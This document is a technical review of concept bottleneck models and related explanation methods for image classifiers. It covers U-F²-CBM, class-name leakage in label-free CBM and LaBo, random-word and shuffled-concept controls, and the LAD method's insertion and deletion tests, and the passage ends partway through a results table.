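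Accuracy for landbirds on land fell slightly, from 98% to 95%. Chen and colleagues report only these two groups, both with land backgrounds. A classifier that had simply become more likely to predict "waterbird" would show the same pattern. Measuring accuracy for landbirds on water would show whether this had happened.

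## A 20,000-word vocabulary without class names that still predicts the class

BEE filters a list for people to read, and the classifier would work the same without it. U-F²-CBM, a concept bottleneck model, instead makes its predictions from a filtered list of common English words, and it is almost as accurate as the classifier it starts from. Simple algebra shows that a long enough list can predict the class whatever its words mean, so this accuracy does not show that the classifier recognises things by their attributes.

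*Unlocking Text Capabilities in Vision Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) described an earlier version of the method. Sammani and colleagues published the current version in June 2026 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. In the method's name, U stands for "unsupervised" and F² for "free" twice, because the method needs neither labels nor CLIP.

### Mapping a classifier's embeddings to text

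The method starts from a trained classifier, such as an ImageNet ResNet-50, and leaves it unchanged. A separate text encoder, MiniLM, converts any phrase into an embedding of 384 numbers. The method trains only a small three-layer network, which maps the classifier's image embeddings to vectors of the same length as the text embeddings.

For each class, the text encoder embeds a prompt such as "an image of a goldfish". The class score sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the mapped picture and the prompt for class i. Training minimises

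L = −Σ oᵢ log( exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) )

where oᵢ is the probability that the original classifier gives to class i. The correct label does not appear in this formula. If the original classifier gives a picture of a tiger shark a 60% probability of being a great white shark, the mapping has to learn that mistake too.

Earlier methods mapped a classifier's embeddings into CLIP's space, and Sammani and colleagues object that this explains CLIP rather than the classifier. They also give the mapping only the class names. They consider adding descriptions or WordNet categories "cheating" because the mapping could then learn attributes that the original classifier does not use.

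Across 40 classifiers, the mapping lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points on average. But for DINOv2-B, accuracy rose from 84.22% to 84.40%, so the mapped classifier and the original must disagree on some pictures.

The printed pseudocode uses cosine similarities directly as scores. These lie between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 classes the formula cannot give any class a probability above about 0.7%. Either the real code multiplies the similarities by some factor, or the mapping learns which class should rank first without reproducing the original probabilities.

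### The filter and the accuracy

The vocabulary starts as the 20,000 most common English words. GPT-4o-mini then helps filter out class names, the words in them, synonyms, broader categories and sibling species.

However, the filter misses some terms. Sammani and colleagues report "duck" among the top concepts for the class "drake" and call it meaningful. A drake is a male duck, so "duck" is a broader category and the filter should have removed it.

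The bottleneck costs most classifiers one or two points of accuracy on ImageNet:

| Classifier | Original | After mapping | With the word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.8% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.3% | 80.1% | 78.1% |
| ViT-B/16, older weights | 81.1% | 80.7% | 79.3% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 84.2% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| BeiT-L/16 | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

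Sammani and colleagues emphasise that even the older ResNet-50 beats bottleneck models built on CLIP's ResNet-50, including DN-CBM. The higher accuracy comes from starting with a better ImageNet classifier. U-F²-CBM loses 2.2 points here, whereas DN-CBM lost only 0.4 points compared with a linear layer on the same embeddings. U-F²-CBM is impressive because it needs no labelled pictures to connect words with classes.

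### How the class name gets back in

Let f be the mapped picture, written as a row of 384 numbers. Let C be a table with one row for each concept's embedding, and U a table with one row for each class prompt's embedding. The model first computes the picture's similarity to every concept:

concept scores = f Cᵀ

An ordinary bottleneck model would now learn from labelled pictures how much each concept should count for each class. U-F²-CBM instead uses the similarity between the concept and the class prompt as the weight:

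concept-to-class weights = C Uᵀ

Multiplying the two gives the class scores:

class scores = f CᵀC Uᵀ

The filter removes "tiger shark" from C, but the name is still in U. If "fins" has a large weight for "tiger shark", that is because the text encoder places the two phrases close together, and no picture of a shark influenced that weight.

Without the bottleneck, the mapped classifier's scores are f Uᵀ. The bottleneck only inserts CᵀC, a 384 by 384 Gram matrix, between f and Uᵀ. If CᵀC is a positive multiple of the identity matrix, the predictions stay the same.

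A two-dimensional example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the class names have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the only two concepts are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Then

CᵀC = [1, 0.96; 0.96, 1]

For a mapped picture f = (a, b), the original scores are a and b. The new scores are a + 0.96b and 0.96a + b, which differ by 0.04(a − b). The gap between the two classes shrinks to a twenty-fifth of its original size but keeps its sign, so the predicted class never changes. Neither concept names a class, and each is quite similar to both classes.

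Preserving the prediction depends on the word list being balanced. Suppose the concepts are (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), which both lean towards the second class. The scores for the picture (0.96, 0.28) then change from 0.96 and 0.28 to 0.48 and 0.92, which flips the prediction. CᵀC can stretch some directions much more than others, although Sammani and colleagues write that they "only scale" the original class vectors and therefore preserve the classifier's basic reasoning. The small loss of accuracy shows that the stretching does little harm with their word list, but the formula does not rule out harm in general.

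### Exact recovery from any words

Different weights remove the distortion completely. Replace C Uᵀ with

C(CᵀC)⁻¹Uᵀ

and the class scores become

f Cᵀ · C(CᵀC)⁻¹Uᵀ = f Uᵀ

These scores equal the scores without the bottleneck for every picture and every class. The only condition is that C has full column rank, meaning that the concept embeddings span the embedding space. For MiniLM, this requires 384 words with linearly independent embeddings. A vocabulary that still has thousands of varied words after filtering will almost certainly meet this condition. A set of 384 surnames with linearly independent embeddings would also meet it, even though surnames do not describe the classes.

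For the balanced pair of concepts and the picture (0.96, 0.28), the two sets of weights give these results:

| Concept | Picture's concept score | Similarity weight, first class | Similarity weight, second class | Exact weight, first class | Exact weight, second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.936 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.857 | −2.143 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.800 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −2.143 | 2.857 |
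| Class score | | 1.229 | 1.202 | 0.960 | 0.280 |

Both versions predict the first class. The second concept contributes 0.48 in favour of that class with similarity weights, but 1.71 against it with exact weights. Two bottlenecks can therefore use the same concepts and make the same prediction for every picture, yet give opposite explanations. We cannot tell from the predictions alone which explanation to believe.

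Others have proved related results for concept layers with random weights. *VLG-CBM* (2024) shows that a linear classifier on top of k random concepts can approximate any linear classifier on the original embeddings of length d, with an expected squared error of at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖²

when k is smaller than d. Here w is the weight vector to copy and λ is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction. Once k reaches d, the error is zero. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add that fewer concepts are enough if the embeddings occupy only a flat, lower-dimensional part of the space. They reconstruct the embedding with a pseudoinverse, which is also the operation behind the exact weights above.

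U-F²-CBM does not use these exact weights, but its accuracy is no better as evidence about the words, because its class scores depend on the concepts only through CᵀC. Many different tables have the same CᵀC. In the balanced example, replacing the two concepts with (0.99, 0.99) and (0.14, −0.14) leaves every class score the same, apart from rounding. The first replacement is a blend of the original two concepts, and the second is a difference between them. One could scramble the full vocabulary in the same way, so that each "concept" mixes thousands of words, without changing any prediction.

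High accuracy from a class-neutral list thus proves that the mapped picture still carries the information needed to choose the class and that the remaining words preserve enough of it. This result is informative because a short or lopsided list could fail. It does not prove that the classifier identifies sharks by their fins, or that the filter has removed information about the class rather than just the most obvious words for it.

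Two of the ablations fit this reading. Sammani and colleagues found that the general word list gave higher accuracy than concepts written by a language model. This makes sense if accuracy depends on how evenly the words cover the embedding space rather than how well they describe the classes. They also tried four text encoders with ResNet-50, and accuracy after mapping stayed between 75.73% and 75.80%. They attribute this to even weaker encoders being able to understand class names. But a flexible mapping might also work with 1,000 arbitrary, well-separated vectors, in which case the encoder's understanding would hardly matter.

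### Switching off a class's own concepts

To show that the concepts matter, Sammani and colleagues took ten ImageNet classes and had a language model write five concepts for each. For the tench, a freshwater fish, these were "fish", "freshwater", "fins", "dorsal" and "olive". (The strict filter would have removed "fish".) For each picture, they set the scores of the true class's five concepts to zero. With ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 76.0%, and four other classifiers lost about as much.

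The drop shows that the bottleneck uses these concepts, but not that the original classifier does. The weights are similarities to the class name, so a class's own five concepts probably have some of the largest weights for it. Setting those concepts to zero will usually lower the class's score even if ResNet-50 does not use fins.

Without any of the concepts written for the correct class, the model still identified that class in 76.0% of the pictures, compared with the 10% that guessing among ten classes would give. It used only concepts written for the other nine classes, which included chainsaws, churches and golf balls. We would expect this from the algebra.

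A second experiment used 140 pictures of birds on atypical backgrounds, 55 of them made with an image generator. The five classifiers got 53% to 54% right, barely better than guessing between the two classes. Reducing all concepts other than birds to a tenth of their strength raised accuracy to about 59%. Each classifier got only six to nine more pictures right, and all five were tested on the same pictures, so the evidence is weak.

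It is also unclear where the bias that the intervention corrected came from. The original classifiers had never learned the classes "waterbird" and "landbird", so those classes were defined only by text prompts. As with BEE's list for Waterbirds, the class names alone may explain why a concept such as "beach" favours "waterbird".

### Concept scores as translated class scores

The main argument that the mapping preserves the original classifier's reasoning is that it is trained to reproduce that classifier's outputs from its frozen features. This is an advantage over training a new classifier on labels. If firefighters beside a peafowl make the original classifier predict "fire truck", a good mapping will make the same error.

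But reproducing the classifier's error does not mean the concept list will reveal its cause. Training pulls the mapped picture towards the prompt "an image of a fire truck", and so towards words that the text encoder places nearby. "Ladder" and "siren" could then score highly even though the picture shows only a bird and some people, and readers would see a plausible explanation for a prediction that actually relied on a shortcut.

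The link between concept scores and class scores is even tighter than this example suggests. Let s = f Uᵀ be the mapped classifier's scores for the 1,000 classes. If the class prompts also reach all 384 directions, which is very likely, one can recover the mapped picture from these scores and write

concept scores = s U(UᵀU)⁻¹Cᵀ

Everything to the right of s comes from the text encoder and is the same for every picture, so each concept score is a weighted sum of the class scores, with fixed weights. In the two-class example, the score of the concept (0.8, 0.6) is 0.8 times the first class score plus 0.6 times the second. The concept scores therefore restate the class scores in other words and add no information about the picture.

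Such a translation can still be useful, since the 1,000 scores contain much more information than which class ranks first. A newspaper beside a dog in a picture might raise the score for "crossword", which would raise words related to print. But a feature of the picture can influence the word list only if it influences the class scores, and which words represent it depends on the text encoder.

Sammani and colleagues tested how well the mapping works beyond ImageNet's class names by using it to classify the scenes in Places365. ResNet-50 got 10.6% right, compared with 0.24% for a version with shuffled weights. So the mapped pictures carry some meaning for new phrases, although a few scene classes, such as churches, overlap with ImageNet's. Sammani and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the classifier's own limits, but they later report 51.6% for a bottleneck model built on ResNet-50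 for Places365. This suggests that the features contain much more information about scenes than the mapping to ImageNet's names preserved.

### Scorpions, drakes and dumbbells

The main example explanations use the list that Oikarinen and colleagues built for ImageNet with GPT-3, not the filtered 20,000 words. That list contains longer, more descriptive phrases. For a picture of a scorpion, the top concepts describe a venomous desert animal with a lizard-like body, claws on its legs and large claws like a crab's.

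A scorpion classifier may well use claws, which are visible in a picture. Venom is not, so a picture can support "venomous" only indirectly, by looking like an animal that people describe as venomous, and a text encoder already links the word "scorpion" with venom. "Desert" could refer to sand in the photograph or to the same kind of association. Because the list describes scorpions well, it is hard to tell what this classifier responded to.

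With the 20,000 common words, the influence of the class names becomes obvious. The top concepts for the duck class "drake" include "Rihanna", "Robbie" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the name with the musician Drake. A classifier could not have learned that association from pictures of birds. For "African grey", a parrot, the top concepts include "Ethiopian", "Tanzania", "purple" and "blue".

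Sammani and colleagues respond that the wrong associations contribute only about 0.01% of the prediction score. That is reassuring about the prediction but not about the explanation, because the average contribution across 20,000 words is 0.005%, and even a top-ranked word may contribute very little. "Duck", which appears in the same short list as "Rihanna", probably doesn't explain much of the score either.

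*VLG-CBM* reports a test of this problem on three earlier bottleneck models that did not limit the number of concepts per class. Keeping only the five concepts with the largest weights for each bird species changed a large share of these models' predictions, so a short list of concepts from such a model leaves out much of what determines its answers. The same warning applies to U-F²-CBM, which gives practically every word some weight for every class.

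In another example, Sammani and colleagues compare hammerhead sharks with tiger sharks, this time without the filter. They say that "harpoon" and "lobster hammer" reflect the hammerhead's distinctive head and drive the prediction. "Lobster hammer" could rank highly just because it shares the word "hammer" with the class name. A harpoon doesn't look much like a hammerhead's head, but people use harpoons on sharks.

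The dumbbell is their best candidate for a real shortcut. The top concept for one picture is "lift arm on the side", and they say most training pictures of dumbbells show an arm lifting one. Google Research's 2015 *Inceptionism* provides independent evidence that image classifiers can learn this association. The pictures it showed of dumbbells, generated from a network's own representation, all included a weightlifter's arm. Google Research suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without one. No text encoder was involved, so the arms cannot have come from associations with the word "dumbbell".

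This makes the explanation from U-F²-CBM plausible, but it does not confirm that the method detected the bias. A text encoder can learn from sentences alone that people lift dumbbells with their arms. The phrase "lift arm on the side" also sounds more like part of a garbage truck, another ImageNet class, and GPT-3 may have written it for that class. Even so, the words "lift" and "arm" would bring it close to "dumbbell".

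One could check this by producing an explanation without a picture. The method measures a concept's importance by multiplying its similarity to the mapped picture by its similarity to the class prompt. Replacing the picture with u, the embedding of the prompt "an image of a dumbbell", makes the importance of a concept c equal to (c · u)². If "lift arm on the side" still ranks first, the photograph was not needed to put it there. Finding out whether the original classifier relies on arms would still require running it on images of the same dumbbells with and without an arm and comparing its predictions.

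## Concept bottlenecks with class names removed: leakage and random-word controls

Unlike U-F²-CBM, most concept bottleneck models learn their concept-to-class weights from labelled images. The last layer can then use any information in the concept scores that helps distinguish the classes, even if it is unrelated to the concepts' names. Removing class names from the concept list does not prevent this.

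### Two rules for deleting names

Oikarinen and colleagues helped make name removal routine with their label-free CBM. They use three prompts to ask GPT-3 for each class's most important features, its broader categories, and the things most commonly seen around it. Each prompt contains the class name, so GPT-3 can easily repeat it in its answers. The researchers delete concepts with a similarity above 0.85 to a class name or above 0.9 to a concept already on the list. They also remove phrases longer than 30 characters, concepts that CLIP hardly detects in the training pictures, and concepts that the model fails to learn.

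GPT-3 generated 177 concepts for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The class-name filter removed ten of them: "a cat", "a deer", "a horse", "a plane", "a car", "car", "cars", "vehicle", "animal" and "truck driver". Removing "truck driver" is unfortunate because if a classifier relied on drivers as a shortcut, much like the fire crew, the filter would hide it.

The filters do make the explanations more informative. Without any of them, the three largest weights for "automobile" belong to "cars", "car" and "a car". With all of them, the largest belong to "four wheels" and "a steering wheel". The class-name filter hardly changes accuracy, which is 86.26% with the filter and 86.74% without it on CIFAR-10, and 71.89% and 71.93% on ImageNet. This could mean that the model recognises cars as well by their wheels as it would by a concept called "car", or that the last layer does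 not need the concepts' meanings at all.

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, remove class names by matching text. For their model, LaBo, GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a smaller language model splits them into short phrases. The researchers replace any class name in a phrase with a broader category, so "leaves of the orange dahlia" becomes "leaves of the flower". They delete phrases that contain all the words of a class name in another order, such as "a cake made of carrot" for the class "carrot cake". LaBo then selects 50 phrases per class, scores them with CLIP and trains a linear layer on the scores.

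Keeping the class names raised LaBo's accuracy by 0.03 to 1.8 percentage points on five datasets with 16 training pictures per class. On Flower, which has 102 kinds of flower, accuracy rose from 92.37% to 93.18%.

Text matching also misses other names for a class. One of the top three concepts for "tiger lily" is that its scientific name is Lilium columbianum. The top concepts for the Barberton daisy include that it is named after the city of Barberton, and a scientific name that belongs to the dandelion. A photograph cannot show a plant's Latin name, so these phrases must be useful to the classifier for some other reason.

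Recent papers still use similar filters. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the label-free filters to CIFAR-100, where they cut the average number of concepts per class from 26.42 to 17.49. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also builds on them but treats the class-name filter as optional.

### How a tail can separate cats from dogs

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a classifier that tells dogs from cats by its scores for "head" and "tail". Both animals have heads and tails, so the meanings of these concepts cannot help distinguish them, but the scores still can because they are graded.

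Suppose every picture shows a cat or a dog with a tail. In this made-up example, CLIP's score for "tail" averages 0.240 for cats and 0.250 for dogs, perhaps because captions mention dogs' tails more often. Within each class, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.003. Anyone looking at the scores would say that every picture contains the concept, but a last layer that predicts "dog" whenever the score exceeds 0.245 is right about 95% of the time.

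Label-free CBM rescales each concept's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before they reach the last layer. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the average "tail" scores of 0.240 for cats and 0.250 for dogs become about −0.86 and +0.86. "Tail" would then appear in the explanation as strong evidence for a dog, and a reader might conclude that the cats in the training pictures had no visible tails.

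Long lists make leakage easier. Suppose "tail" separated the animals less well, with each class's average only 0.2 standard deviations from the midpoint. Alone, it would give the right answer 58% of the time. With 100 such concepts whose random variations are independent, the last layer could be right 98% of the time. The algebra for U-F²-CBM describes the extreme case, in which a long and varied enough list preserves everything in the embedding.

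Rounding the scores to "present" or "absent" helps if the cut-off is sensible. With a cut-off of 0.2, every animal counts as having a tail, so the difference between cats and dogs disappears. But with a cut-off of 0.245, the rounded "tail" concept distinguishes dogs from cats correctly 95% of the time. Yes-or-no concepts, which researchers call hard concepts, can therefore leak too.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define the amount of leakage as

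I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the class, c the true concepts, ĉ the predicted concept scores and H the remaining uncertainty about the class. In the example with tails, the true concept is always "present", which leaves one bit of uncertainty between cat and dog. Knowing which side of 0.245 the score falls on reduces this to about 0.3 bits, so at least 0.7 bits leak.

Makonnen and colleagues tested their estimates on synthetic data with known levels of leakage. The estimates generally fell as leakage fell, although a few were negative, which should be impossible by definition. The measure also requires true concept labels, which label-free models lack.

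### Training on another picture's concepts

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures. A picture of a beaver might get all the concept labels of a bus, while its class label remains "beaver". Each concept stays as common as before, and the same concepts still occur together, but they are no longer related to the pictures. After retraining on this data, a model that predicts through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100.

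Label-free CBM got 65.3% right. With the correct concepts it gets 64.8%. A bottleneck model with hard concepts fell to 1.0%.

The difference probably comes from what the two models learn from shuffled concepts. In label-free CBM, each concept score is a weighted sum of the entries of the picture's embedding. Training on shuffled concepts makes the weights fairly arbitrary, but hundreds of arbitrary sums still contain most of the information in the embedding, and the last layer can use it. The hard model estimates the probability that each concept is present. With shuffled labels, the best estimate is the concept's overall frequency, which is the same for every picture and so carries no information about the class.

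Park had to switch off one of label-free CBM's own filters for this test, because it would otherwise have removed every concept and so revealed the problem. The result shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest, though they may still be meaningful in a model trained on the correct concepts.

Park also corrected the models' concept scores on test pictures, one concept at a time and in random order:

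| Model and dataset | No corrections | 10 concepts corrected | 50 concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| Hard concepts, CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Label-free CBM, CIFAR-100 | 64.8% | 64.0% | 61.2% |
| Hard concepts, CIFAR-100 | 62.0% | 62.6% | 64.0% |

Correcting the concept scores in label-free CBM makes it a worse classifier, even though accurate information about a concept should not. This happens because each correction replaces a graded score with a standard value for "present" or "absent", which erases the small differences that the last layer was using. Some of the drop may instead occur because the corrected scores form combinations that never appeared in training.

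### Random strings and Roman law

Another control keeps the training procedure but replaces the concept words. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026) used either random strings such as "yeoxs" or Roman law terms such as "jurisprudentes". Linear bottleneck models reached more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 with either list. Class names were unnecessary because the last layer learns from labelled images which concept scores go with which class.

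Tapli and colleagues point out that label-free CBM multiplies the embedding by one matrix to get the concept scores and by a second to get the class scores, which is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. They conclude that the model's behaviour does not depend on the concept set. This goes slightly too far, because a short list, or a last layer that may use only a few concepts, limits what that single matrix can be. But their experiment shows that ordinary lists can be long enough that the words don't matter much.

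LaBo's results on ImageNet fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues generated the phrases with GPT-3 models of four sizes. With one training picture per class, accuracy was 51.1% with the largest model's phrases and 43.1% with the smallest's. With all the training pictures, almost 1,300 per class, the figures were 83.97% and 83.96%. LaBo's initial weights link each phrase to the class it was written for, so good phrases help when labelled pictures are scarce. With plenty of pictures, the last layer can apparently learn to be about as accurate with worse phrases.

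Individual explanations can get worse even when accuracy does not. One of LaBo's top three concepts for "horse" on CIFAR-10 is "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which describes a truck. Yang and colleagues also asked people to judge the highest-weighted phrases for a sample of classes, and on average a phrase fitted only 24% of the pictures of its class.

Sun and colleagues used random concepts as a baseline for a removal test. They ranked a model's concepts by importance and removed the top ones, expecting a model that depends on the concepts' meanings to fail quickly. After losing its top 10% of concepts, a linear model with purely random "concepts" kept about 90% accuracy on Flower and about 20% on CIFAR-100. The Flower result shows that a model can spread information about the classes thinly over its concepts. However, a slow decline does not prove leakage, because a model with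 meaningful concepts that include both "long beak" and "pointed beak" could also lose one of them without losing much accuracy.

Two easily confused studies from 2023 compared random words with descriptions written by a language model. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues trained a linear layer on CLIP's scores for each list. Across eight datasets, a large number of random words did almost as well as the same number of descriptions. As in the Roman law experiment, the words CLIP scored did not include the class name, so the trained layer must have extracted the class from scores for irrelevant words.

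*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues) introduced WaffleCLIP, which keeps the class name in every prompt. Each prompt reads "a photo of a tench, which has" followed by random words or characters, with the class name changed for each class, and WaffleCLIP averages CLIP's scores over several such prompts per class. It improved on plain CLIP about as much as language-model descriptions did. This improvement is not leakage, because WaffleCLIP trains no last layer. Most of the accuracy comes from the class name, and the descriptions seem to help largely because averaging over varied prompts helps. The result gives good reason to doubt explanations that credit a prediction to the descriptions, but it does not show that random words can replace a class name.

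### Comparing true with predicted concepts

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measured leakage on datasets with human-labelled concepts. They sorted the concepts by how strongly the true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. They trained one simple classifier on the true labels of the first few concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts, then repeated this, adding more concepts each time. If the scores predict the class better than the true labels do, they must contain extra information about the class. The leakage score averages this advantage and runs from 0 to 1.

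One dataset, Shapes3d, consists of computer-generated scenes, and the task is to detect a red pill. The colour of the background is irrelevant to this task, so a classifier that can detect red pills from scores for background colours is using leaked information. For CelebA, the task was to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 attributes, and for CUB to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes. All the models used the same concepts, so the differences do not come from the choice of words:

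| Model | Source of concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | people | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP similarities | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| LaBo | CLIP similarities | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | an object detector | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The standard bottleneck leaks even though people labelled its concepts. Label-free CBM and LaBo leak much more on Shapes3d but hardly at all on CUB. The low scores on CUB don't necessarily mean that the concepts are accurate, because the score is zero whenever the predicted concepts are no more informative than the true ones, and this can also happen when the predictions are wrong. CLIP's labels for CUB had an average precision of only 53%, so many of them were probably wrong.

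### How much the remedies help

Hard concepts have the best evidence for reducing leakage. In Park's shuffled test on CIFAR-100, they reduced accuracy from 65.3% to 1.0%, which removes all the leakage that the test can detect. In ordinary use, they lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on CIFAR-100 (from 64.8% to 62.0%) and did not lower it on CIFAR-10. Park's own model keeps the hard concepts and also learns which of them tend to occur together, such as black wings and a black body. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 65.5% with the correct concepts and 1.0% with shuffled ones, so avoiding this kind of leakage need not reduce accuracy.

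The shuffled test cannot detect every kind of leakage. Park's concept labels for CIFAR-100 come from CLIP, and if CLIP marked "tail" as present for dogs and absent for cats, a hard model would learn those labels. Shuffling would remove the link between the label and the class, and accuracy would fall to chance, even though the original concept had actually detected dogs. Sun and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that adding meaningless hard concepts can improve a model's accuracy.

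Using few concepts per prediction should also help, but it is harder to say how much. In the made-up example with weak concepts, five concepts would give the right answer 67% of the time and a hundred would give it 98% of the time. For this reason, *VLG-CBM* recommends comparing models at a small, fixed number of concepts per class, such as five. Label-free CBM gives each class 25 to 35 concepts with non-zero weights, and Park's result suggests this is too many to prevent leakage.

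Yang and colleagues found that reducing LaBo from 50 phrases per class to one lowered its average accuracy on 11 datasets from 85.7% to 79.0%. But even one phrase per class provides 1,000 graded scores on ImageNet, more than the 768 numbers in the embeddings they used, so the total length of the list matters too. Yan and colleagues used only 32 attributes in total for the 200 bird species and stayed close to the accuracy of their longest lists. A random list of the same length would be the right comparison, since 32 graded scores can still leak information.

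VLG-CBM's labels are meant to tie each concept to something visible. A concept is labeled as present only if an object detector, Grounding DINO, can locate it in the picture. In Debole and colleagues' comparison, leakage on Shapes3d was 0.06 for VLG-CBM and 0.64 for label-free CBM, but VLG-CBM's predictions there were barely better than guessing. On CelebA, VLG-CBM had more leakage than label-free CBM, at 0.92 compared with 0.53. The detector's labels were excellent for birds, with 97% precision and 90% recall, but poor for faces, at 56% and 54%. The detector's accuracy limits how well concepts can be grounded, and these results do not show that grounding reliably reduces leakage.

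Tapli and colleagues propose adding a non-linear step between the embedding and the concept scores, so that the model is no longer equivalent to a single matrix. This rules out their algebraic shortcut, but the last layer still receives graded scores. In the example with cats and dogs, a non-linear network that reproduced CLIP's scores of 0.240 and 0.250 would leak as much as a linear one.

Sun and colleagues remove the trained last layer. In their model, SupCBM, a language model lists concepts for each class, and the class score is the sum of those concepts' scores. When they removed the most important concepts, accuracy fell faster than in LaBo, which they interpret as less leakage. But SupCBM labels each training picture only with concepts from its own class's list. If "fan tail" is listed only for goldfish, the model learns to give it a high score for goldfish and a low score for every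 other fish, including those that have a fan tail. The "fan tail" score then detects goldfish, so the class information has moved from the last layer into the concept.

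## Electric guitars and retinal scans: inserting and deleting named concepts

A concept bottleneck model replaces at least the last layer of a classifier, so its explanations describe the new model. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), by Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, presents Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), a method that leaves the classifier unchanged and fits named concepts to its internal activations. For a photograph of an electric guitar, LAD outputs a list of phrases such as "maple neck" and "tuning pegs", each with a heat map and a percentage.

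The researchers tested the concepts by removing them from the activations and by putting them back. LAD scores well on both tests, but neither test depends on whether the phrases are right.

### From a class name to 25 phrases

LAD needs a separate list for each class. The language model GPT-4o-mini receives the class name and must write 25 visible features of two or three words each, without using the name or its synonyms. A program then deletes phrases that contain a word from the class name or filler such as "object". It keeps those that also contain a word for a colour, part, material or similar attribute, which may be why "ambulance text" is on the list for "ambulance".

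CLIP ranks the remaining phrases by their similarity to the average embedding of up to 100 pictures of the class. The program works down this ranking and skips any phrase whose similarity to an earlier choice is 0.80 or more. If fewer than 25 phrases are left, GPT-4o-mini generates more.

The next step links the phrases to places in the pictures. LAD draws a small red circle at each of 49 positions in a picture, one at a time, and uses CLIP to compare each marked copy with each phrase. The results for all the pictures form a matrix S, with a row for every position and a column for every phrase. The classifier's own activations at the same positions form a matrix A. LAD then looks for a matrix W, with no negative entries, that minimises

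½‖A − SWᵀ‖²

Each column of W is the pattern of activations that goes with one phrase. Ordinary non-negative matrix factorisation learns both S and W, and someone has to name the patterns afterwards. LAD fixes S in advance, so each pattern has a name from the start.

To explain a new picture, LAD keeps W fixed and finds the amounts of the 25 patterns that best reproduce the picture's activations. These amounts become the heat maps. LAD doesn't use CLIP at this stage, so a phrase is only as reliable as the link to its pattern that was created during fitting. The evidence for these links is mostly example pictures, in which the heat map for "maple neck" falls on the necks of the guitars.

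The percentages give each pattern's share of the reconstruction, not its effect on the class score. Suppose "polished wood" has the pattern (3, 0), "maple neck" has (0, 1), and a picture contains one unit of each. Their shares are 75% and 25%. But if the class weight vector for "electric guitar" is (0.1, 2), "polished wood" adds 0.3 to the class score and "maple neck" adds 2.

### A list without the name, derived from the class

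The filter removes most phrases that name the class, but the prompt includes the class name, and pictures of the class determine the ranking. GPT-4o-mini has no access to the classifier or its training pictures, so it can only propose things that people commonly associate with the class. The list therefore describes what people expect an electric guitar to look like. The ranking probably matters less than the prompt, since it only decides which of two similar phrases to keep and which phrases to drop when there are more than 25.

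Some of these may be shortcuts. The guitar list includes "stage lighting" and "musician posture", and the ambulance list includes "paramedics nearby", similar to the fire crew on BEE's list. LAD is far less likely to produce an unexpected association, such as the lilac flowers in pictures of monarch butterflies.

Lists drawn from captions, like BEE's, can include such surprises because the captions describe the pictures. For "bald eagle", BEE's list has "row of american flags", while LAD's has "sharp talons", "wide wingspan" and "perched on branch". LAD's phrases describe an eagle better, but GPT-4o-mini would have written them even if the classifier ignored talons.

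If a shortcut is missing from the list, the explanation can also attribute its effect to another concept. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier responds to coloured calibration patches and none of the 25 phrases mentions them. The fit still has to reproduce the activations that the patches cause, so it may assign them to "surrounding redness", one of LAD's phrases for melanoma. A doctor would then see a medical reason for a prediction that relied on the patches.

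### What the two tests measure

Akash and colleagues compare LAD mainly with an earlier method that leaves its concepts unnamed. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, learn both matrices but add a second term to what they minimise:

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

Here U holds the learned amounts, h gives the classifier's predicted probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as two sets of probabilities move apart. The KL term is included because a close copy of the activations can still lead to a different prediction. CRAFT is a method without this term, and when its reconstructions were used for pictures of trains that a classifier had all recognised, only 40% of the predictions remained correct.

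Bhusal and colleagues also describe the two tests. Deletion tests whether the top concepts are necessary for the prediction. It removes concepts from the activations in order of importance and records the accuracy after each step. The score is the area above the accuracy curve, so a fast drop gives a high score. Insertion tests whether the top concepts are sufficient. It starts from a blank representation and adds the most important concepts first, and a faster recovery in accuracy gives a higher score.

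These are the scores with 25 concepts per class. ICE is another factorisation method without names:

| Pictures and test | LAD | FACE | CRAFT | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, insertion | 0.973 | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.907 |
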